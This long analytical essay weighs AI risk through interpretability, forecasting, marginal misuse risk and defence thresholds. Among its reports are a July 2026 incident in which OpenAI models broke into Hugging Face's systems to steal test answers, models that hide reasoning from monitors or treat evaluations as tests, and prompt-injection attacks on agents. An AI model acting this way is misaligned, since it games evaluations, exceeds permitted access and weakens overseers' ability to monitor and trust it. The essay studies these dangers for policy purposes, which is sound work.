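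Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron does the same job in two unrelated contexts, adding the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata counts too many neurons as having a single meaning, and that the work doesn't significantly change the overall picture. He also doubts that readable neurons would guarantee a complete account of the model. For example, he says, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

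The example is silly, but the objection is Perrow's, applied to neurons instead of valves. If Cammarata is right, AI models are less opaque than people thought but have just as much interactive complexity.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how models work, but it now favours research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a full account has proved difficult, and that Anthropic needs answers sooner because its models have already acted against instructions on real computer systems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

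Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey's other reason is that newer models can do more of this reasoning without writing it down, which can make dangers harder to see. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier, less capable Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

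A newer method tries to translate the unwritten part. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. The training rewarded both copies for better reconstructions but didn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now routinely runs monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

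### Advantages over a reactor

AI models are unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can copy one exactly, run it again on the same input, change a single weight and compare the results. Engineers cannot rerun the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979 with a better indicator light, and doctors in the 1940s could not compare how the same patient fared with and without DES.

Domingues and colleagues made 104 fine-tuned models, and for 12 of their 13 datasets they trained matching models on the same questions with good answers. The matching models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the bad answers, rather than the fine-tuning itself, were a likely cause of that behaviour in the other models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the originals. This helped an auditor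 find behaviours that somebody had deliberately trained into the models, but the neurons were usually worse than purpose-trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

These advantages depend on access. Outsiders can inspect every number in an openly released model, but only OpenAI's staff could examine the internals of GPT-4o as Wang and colleagues did. Copying a model also doesn't reproduce the websites and people it will deal with.

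An AI model, unlike an aircraft fuselage, may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs that the model was treating some situations as tests, though it did not mention this in its output. If a model changes its behaviour when tested, even a thousand reruns of a test may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

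### A flaw that experts missed

AI can also reveal dangers in other technologies. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for 60 hours, which cost about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, and PostQuantum.com reports that its designers withdrew it the next day.

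The flaw was knowable. Experts had looked for weaknesses and missed it, but a new way of searching found it. Ordinary software has many such flaws. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Attackers can search with AI too, so finding a flaw sooner helps only if defenders find it first.

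The claim that complex technologies hide their dangers usually assumes that people's ability to inspect them stays the same as they become more complex. That ability improved in the case of HAWK, a signature scheme. But HAWK was a favourable case for AI, because mathematicians can define exactly what it means to break a signature scheme and can check whether an attack works. Nobody has an equally exact definition of bad behaviour by an AI model.

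## How well have the dangers of AI been predicted?

If no one could understand the dangers of AI, people who tried to predict them should have done badly. We can check this because enough of them wrote their predictions down, one as early as 1960. A prediction can name the right type of harm but be wrong about its timing or severity, so we need to mark these three things separately.

### Four early warnings

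In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. He worried about machines that act too fast for people to step in. He wrote that before starting one, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning leave out something the country wants, such as its own survival, the machine may sacrifice everything else to win on points.

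No machine has done that to a country, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face followed the same pattern on a small scale. OpenAI's models broke into the company's computers to steal the answers to a test and get a high score.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) restated Wiener's worry in engineering terms. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote it with five other researchers. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it learns to close its eyes. They called this reward hacking and expected it to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

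By 2026 reward hacking was common enough that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a search for it as a normal step in testing a model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses both software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model cheated. Amodei and his colleagues had expected complexity to make the problem worse, as Perrow would have. They described the problem long before today's complex systems existed, though they could not have listed the individual tricks.

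*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked about five years ahead. Its 26 authors expected criminals to use synthetic speech to impersonate people. A year later, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss. The company's insurer believed the caller had used AI. They also imagined an assassin hiding a bomb in a cleaning robot, which would mix with a finance ministry's own robots until it recognised the minister's face. No similar attack has been publicly reported.

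In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, and held back the full version. The company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Holding the model back can't fully explain that lack of evidence, because two recent graduates had built and released their own copy in August with about $50,000 of computing. The misleading articles came later, with better models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites written largely by AI in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later.

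### Election deepfakes

Dozens of countries held elections in 2024, and many people expected them to bring many deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video that imitate real people). That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. This was partly because AI had made fakes easy to produce. Within two weeks, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

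The predicted flood of AI election misinformation did not follow. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, but found no evidence that any of them changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by WIRED journalists. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

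These counts leave out any fake that nobody recognised, and Meta has an obvious interest in its own figure. Still, three quite different methods all gave small numbers. The forecasters were right that fakes would become easy to make. They were probably wrong to assume that propagandists had been short of fakes, because putting a false caption on a genuine photograph had always been easier.

| Warning | Type of harm | Timing | Size |
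|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Right | Gave no date | So far tiny compared with the war he described |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Right | Gave no date | Gave no estimate |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018 | Right about voice fraud, wrong so far about robot assassins | Right about voice fraud | Gave no estimate |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Right | About four years early | Too high for GPT-2 itself |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Right | Right | Much too high |

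The column of "right" answers makes forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were. People still quote Wiener because he turned out to have a point, and a warning that gives no date or scale is hard to get wrong. These warnings also missed some things entirely, including emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered by accident.

### Forecasts of AI progress

How soon a danger arrives depends partly on how fast AI improves, and here forecasters have left a better record, with numbers. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned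 AI tests, and the table gives the probability each group had put on what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

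Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but the four results weren't independent, just as the failures of Challenger's two seals weren't. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

They were not pessimistic about all technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 10,000. Experts have not always underestimated AI, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that their predictions were about right overall when ChatGPT appeared.

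Since then the pace has picked up. METR measures it with the time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or between six and seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks.

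A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 3.3 when d = 7 and about 10 when d = 3.6. Over two years the factors are about 11 and 100, so a forecaster who relied on the older seven-month trend would underestimate the horizon by a factor of about nine if the faster trend held.

People who followed AI closely had trouble keeping up with its progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected the task length at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

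Forecasters can just as easily overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR reported 27 hours in November, which suggests that her first guess was better, though the harder tasks make the comparison rough. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably good arguments that models might have reached eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours.

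There is also a dispute about whether the time horizon measures the right thing. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in real research work, the length of task AI can complete with 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. By his count, the AI Futures Project's original 2025 scenario overestimated these lengths more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap arises because METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and because its testers take longer than people who do the job every day, since they know less of the background.

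But real work is speeding up as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Unfortunately, hacking is easy to check, because an attacker either gets into the computer or doesn't. Forecasts based on checkable tasks may therefore overestimate how fast AI will improve at most office work but be about right for cyberattacks.

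### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about harm itself. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

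For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. These five had the highest average severity, assuming that companies and governments take no extra measures:

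| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking skill | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that rushes out unsafe systems | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information that AI spreads by accident | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts thought that if companies and governments took practical, affordable measures, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12% both for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons. It would still be at least 5% for each of the 24 risks.

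The intervals describe the uncertainty in the average, and the experts' individual estimates varied much more. An average of 20% can mean that everybody said 20%, or that four people in five said 5% and the fifth said 80%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the most extreme outcomes, and especially about risks without a track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When each chose three top concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, cyberattacks and weapons.

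The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are connected. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how the risks are connected, and they warn against reading the results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen.

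The bar for a catastrophe is also lower than it sounds. Some risks already cause losses of more than $10 billion a year, so a familiar problem could qualify if its losses grew tenfold. An expert who expects that is counted as predicting a catastrophe, just like one who expects a million deaths.

Agreement among these experts is good evidence of what informed people worry about, so a government could not easily claim that nobody warned it. The agreement is much weaker evidence that 21.5% is the right number. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Experts who read the same papers can also make the same mistake, as Fukushima's designers and regulators did about earthquakes.

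In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly, so past accuracy doesn't show who is right about those risks either.

### Was the July attack a surprise?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote about the attack a week after the company disclosed it. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) said it was an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident. She added that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

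Written warnings preceded the attack. Wiener had described the motive 66 years earlier, Amodei and his colleagues had named it in 2016, and Saeri's experts had put dangerous capabilities at the top of their list eight months before. As far as the public record shows, nobody had predicted the month or the victim. The attack lasted several days, which left time to react, whereas Wiener had feared there would be none.

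Toner's second point makes it harder to say that people simply ignored this danger. Doctors who prescribed DES after 1971 could have stopped, but AI developers who expect their models to cheat don't yet know how to reliably prevent it through training, even though people understood the danger fairly well.

But some of the missing safeguards needed no new science. According to Toner, no policy at the time would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even a government, what had happened. The US government had begun to insist on safety tests before a model's release, but OpenAI was using one of the two models internally and had not yet released it. She compares this with laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where inspectors check the work inside as well as the products that leave the building.

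Predictions of AI's dangers have mostly been wrong about timing and size, with errors in both directions. These errors matter because a government deciding how much to spend on a danger needs to know roughly how soon it will come and how bad it will be. False alarms, such as the predicted flood of deepfakes, also make the next warning easier to dismiss. On the type of harm, the record looks more like that of asbestos, where there were early warnings, than that of CFCs. People had described machines that cheat to reach their goals decades before one broke into another company's computers. Lawmakers did not need to know when this would happen to require that such incidents be reported.

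## Has AI misuse so far been familiar crime done faster?

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about internet crime, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts that year's losses in AI-related cases at $893 million. That figure doesn't show how much harm AI added, because some of the same criminals would have robbed some of the same people without it. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do.

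### Measuring what AI adds

The calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose a gang makes 1,000 fraudulent calls a month, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The expected monthly loss is $20,000. With AI, the gang makes 5,000 calls and 2% succeed, so the loss rises to $200,000. The marginal risk, meaning the loss added by AI, is $180,000. If banks respond by blocking half of the payments, the loss falls to $100,000 and the marginal risk to $80,000. An estimate that left out the banks' response would be more than double the correct figure.

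Researchers can use records of past crimes to estimate the harm that would occur without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates and case studies, has specialists check the estimates, and only then adds the effect of AI. Where there are no useful records, researchers can run an uplift study. They give one group an AI model and another a search engine and the usual tools, set both the same task, and compare the results.

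This way of judging AI grew out of a dispute over open models, which anyone can download and run. In 2023 Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was how much risk such models add to that of closed models or older technology. A few months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the question into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowing from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

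1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that existed before the new models.
3. List the defences that existed before them.
4. Look for evidence of what the models add.
5. Ask how easily people could strengthen the defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against this list and found gaps in six. In their own trial of the list, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let someone with no skill produce them on a phone.

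*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, brought the idea into government. It advises policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk, and gives search engines as an example of a technology to compare with AI. This was hardly an independent endorsement, since Bommasani had helped write the earlier papers. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats a heightened marginal risk as one reason for including a danger in a company's safety framework.

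Companies and researchers have been slower to measure what AI adds. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools.

### A series of small additions

How much risk AI appears to add depends largely on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

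If every developer compares its model with the last one, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason not to compare new models only with existing ones. The problem is worst with open models, because their developers can't withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high.

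Some companies' policies go further and let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that criminals will use the competitor's model instead. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that a company can rarely be sure how capable or how well protected another company's model is. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

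These objections are good reasons not to use a moving baseline, but they don't show that subtracting a baseline is wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by always comparing with the world before modern AI. This gets harder each year because search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group that uses a search engine is no longer really working without AI.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure can't find a danger nobody has thought of, because it starts with a known threat. It can test whether AI enlarges familiar crimes, but it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar ones there may be.

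### Fraud and impersonation

AI-related cases made up 2% of the million complaints the FBI received in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses. The true share is probably higher, since a victim may never learn that the voice or photograph was fake. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks its AI totals may be too low. But the count covers complaints that referred to AI, so it may also include complaints from people who invested in a bogus AI company and were cheated by ordinary means.

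Fraud was already growing very fast, without much help from AI, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Total losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or by about 57% a year. Over the next three years, they grew by about 27% a year. This slowdown doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because the pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier growth.

INTERPOL (2026) says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The number seems to come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, Chainalysis found that scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest. The ratio is about 4.5, but it compares revenue before costs, not profit. AI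 also may not have caused the difference, because large, well-organised gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports, from the same research, that AI-linked operations received 35.1 payments a day and the others 3.89. The AI-linked operations received about nine times as many payments but 4.5 times the money. If both kinds of operation lasted equally long, the average payment to an AI-linked scam was about half as large. AI-linked scams seem to reach many more people, with no sign that they take more money from each one.

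According to the article, romance and investment scams used to need trained staff who could keep up a conversation for weeks in the target's language. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia fill many of these jobs with victims of human trafficking. AI removes most of the staffing cost, but the scammers still tell the same lies.

On the four questions about kind, AI fraud differs from older fraud mostly in degree. The source is still a criminal who wants money, the mechanism is still deception, and the worst outcome for a victim is still losing everything. The answer on defences is mixed, because people can no longer rely on recognising a voice, a face or a foreigner's clumsy grammar, and they can't count on software to spot the deception for them. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) writes that nobody can reliably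 detect much of the harmful content that AI produces.

Defences that don't depend on spotting the fake, such as ringing back on a known number or stopping the payment, still work. One FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. But victims of these scams reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025 alone, so the bureau would have to enlarge the operation many times over to prevent losses on that scale.

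Fake sexual images are the exception because they do harm once they circulate, even if everyone knows they are fake. Neither ringing back nor detection would help the victim much. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to keep the software out of people's hands. The remaining options were to act against specially adapted models and against the sites and platforms that spread the images.

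### Cyberattacks

Many penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission to find weak points, think AI has brought "speed, not novelty". The phrase is a heading in TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*, an opinion piece by the head of penetration testing at the security company LevelBlue. The piece argues that organisations have largely the same weaknesses as five or ten years ago, such as software without the latest fixes, poor identity checks and accounts with more access than they need, and that AI lets attackers find and use them faster. The author worries that managers who see AI as a new kind of threat will buy exotic new products and leave the old weaknesses unfixed.

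That is sensible advice, but two of the article's examples fit its argument badly. It mentions a recent attack that ran without human supervision, which raises the separate question of whether an AI system can itself be a source of threat. It also describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The article treats this as a familiar failure to check a program's input.

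The label is familiar, but the usual remedy doesn't work for language models. Programmers can often keep ordinary software's instructions strictly separate from the data it handles. A language model receives both as text, and nobody has found a dependable way to stop it from following instructions that appear in the data. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to make AI agents completely secure, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

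In June 2026, specialists convened by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. It concludes that AI is reshaping cyber operations as well as accelerating them, and that attackers will probably benefit first. An attacker can use AI to find and exploit a flaw in less time and fewer steps. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything, and AI can't shorten that work as easily.

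The National Academies think defenders could gain the advantage in the longer run, because they can see inside their own systems and use AI to inspect them continuously. The Academies also say there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence. Their forecast is therefore an informed judgement that nobody can yet check against a reliable measure.

Nadya Bliss, one of the group's members, told ASU News (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker. If AI has removed that requirement, the source of the threat is partly new. An early modelling paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimated the risk in nine scenarios with and without AI, and found it higher with AI in seven. But in its estimates, AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. The paper advises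 against basing decisions on its exact numbers, and it appeared before the models that caused the most alarm in 2026.

The best known of these is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) says it can find and exploit thousands of flaws across the major operating systems, including some that had gone undetected for years. The magazine also reports that Google discovered an attack tool for a previously unknown flaw, and that Google argues it was the first such tool developed with AI.

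Kapoor and colleagues had rated this danger as low only two years before. They said the rating depended partly on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. Anthropic tried to preserve that advantage with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Amazon, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws first.

Such a head start doesn't last long. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open models, have historically trailed the best American ones by roughly six months to a year. The National Academies also expect restrictions on access to buy time, but not to be comprehensive or durable.

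We can't yet tell from crime figures how much damage AI has added. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. That total normally leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs, and some victims don't report any losses. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real attacks, though much of it comes from AI companies' analyses. The former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) agreed that a major AI-enabled attack was coming.

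The practitioners are right that most of the weaknesses are old, so the mechanism has changed little outside AI agents. The worst possible outcome is more severe than it was 25 years ago, mainly because societies depend more on computers. However, speed alone can defeat a defence. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix. It was safe when attackers needed 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. If they now need one day, it is exposed for 29 days, even though the fix works as well as ever. Companies can restore the defence by installing fixes much faster, which is roughly how defenders recovered from the internet worms of the early 2000s.

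### Persuasion

Political campaigns and charities already employ people to change minds, so the marginal risk of AI persuasion depends on how AI compares with those people, rather than with a search engine. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing in experiments. Models have improved since those experiments, so they are probably at least that persuasive now.

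But the people in an experiment have agreed to read or listen. In ordinary life, a campaign has to get people's attention first, and even brilliant AI-generated arguments have no effect on people who ignore them.

A manipulator could try to get around this by hiding the argument inside a chatbot that people already use for other things. Users would already be paying attention and might not notice that its answers favored one side. That would be closer to a new mechanism than a fake news article is, although hidden advertising works in much the same way.

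One popular defence is to require chatbots to identify themselves as artificial. Bommasani and colleagues mention a Utah law that does this for chatbots in various uses. Such laws help against impersonation, but people may still find an argument convincing when they know a machine wrote it, and a propagandist abroad can ignore the law.

Rescorla suggests that better ways to prove where genuine content came from might reduce the risk from AI disinformation. That would help a reader who doubts a photograph or a recording, but disinformation can also persuade by argument, without forged evidence.

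Using AI to persuade people relies on argument, which is an old method, and the kinds of people who want to use it are familiar too. Skilled persuaders used to be expensive and could talk to only a few people at a time, which gave the public an unplanned defence that AI could weaken. Opponents can still use the same tools to argue back, and people can still decline the conversation. The election deepfakes of 2024 had little visible effect, but nobody yet knows whether large-scale AI persuasion would do more harm than earlier propaganda.

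### Biological weapons

Fraud victims can be counted, but no biological attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of AI. The evidence on biological misuse therefore comes from tests of AI models and from uplift studies. Kapoor and colleagues cited two uplift studies from early 2024, which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the relevant information. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

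Models improved quickly after that. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help towards such weapons. That is a cautious standard for adding safeguards, and meeting it does not show that the danger exists.

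Two controlled studies from this period point to different conclusions. In one, described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had people write plans for a simulated biological threat. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The groups were small and each average had a margin of error of 13 points either way, but the 38-point gap is too large to dismiss.

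Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical work instead, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks stood in for skills that somebody could misuse. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

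With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on finishing the whole series. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

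The results most likely differ because the two studies measured different obstacles. A model can improve a written plan directly, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. That supports Kapoor and colleagues' suspicion that information is only part of the difficulty. A trial with beginners is less reassuring about people who already have laboratory experience and lack only the knowledge, because it can't show how much AI would help them.

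A small effect also matters more when the possible harm is larger. If AI made burglaries 1.4 times as common, it would strain insurers and the police. The same proportional increase in the chance of a deliberate epidemic could matter more than all the fraud in the FBI's report, even if the chance stayed very low.

The question about the source matters most for biological weapons. The mechanism would be old, and governments have feared the worst outcome for decades. But one of the main protections has been that few people have both the skill to make these weapons and the wish to use them. If AI let untrained people do the work, that protection would fail, and nobody could make the science difficult again. Governments would then have to rely on measures that work whatever an attacker knows, such as controls on dangerous materials and early detection and containment of outbreaks. The trials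 so far suggest that in 2025 the protection was weakening on written tasks but still largely holding in the laboratory.

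## When does more of the same become something different?

A defence that works against slow attackers can fail against fast ones, even if the attack is otherwise the same. People who say that a large enough change in degree is a change in kind usually mean something like this.

The saying can also be empty. A growing village becomes a town at some point, but only the name changes. A bridge that can hold 40 tonnes has a real limit, and it falls down when one more ordinary lorry brings the load to 41. Anyone who claims that AI has turned a difference of degree into one of kind should be able to say what stops working, and roughly at what point.

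### Two thresholds

Both examples here use invented numbers. In the first, a criminal who cares only about money attacks when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose one attack in a hundred succeeds. If each attack costs $50, a hundred cost $5,000, so a criminal profits on average only if a successful attack brings in more than that. If AI cuts the cost of each attack to $0.50, a successful one has to bring in only more than $50. At that cost, almost anyone with a bank account is worth attacking, not just companies and wealthy people.

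Someone with $2,000 in savings used to be safe without taking precautions because robbing them wasn't worth the trouble. If 1% of attempts succeed, they would have noticed nothing as the cost of an attempt fell from $50 to $21, but below $20 they become a target. Once attempts cost $0.50, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.01% to make stealing less than $5,000 unprofitable again.

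The formula leaves out the risk of arrest and assumes that the success rate stays at 1% however many people the criminal tries. But people who get ten fraudulent calls a day probably learn to hang up.

In the second example, a team can repair 50 software flaws a week. It keeps up if researchers find 40 a week, or even 49. If AI doubles the number from 40 to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 1,560 after a year. A flaw found then would wait about 31 weeks for repair, instead of days.

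The length of the queue overstates the danger if the team repairs the worst flaws first. The team may also get faster. If AI lets it repair 100 flaws a week, the queue shrinks by 20 a week and is gone in a year and a half.

In both examples, a smooth change ends a stable situation. But the threat still comes from the same source, whether that is a thief or flaws that were already in the software. The examples also don't rule out defenders speeding up too. Of the four questions about kind, only the one about defences gets a different answer, and that answer can change back if the defenders catch up.

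### Did computers create new moral problems?

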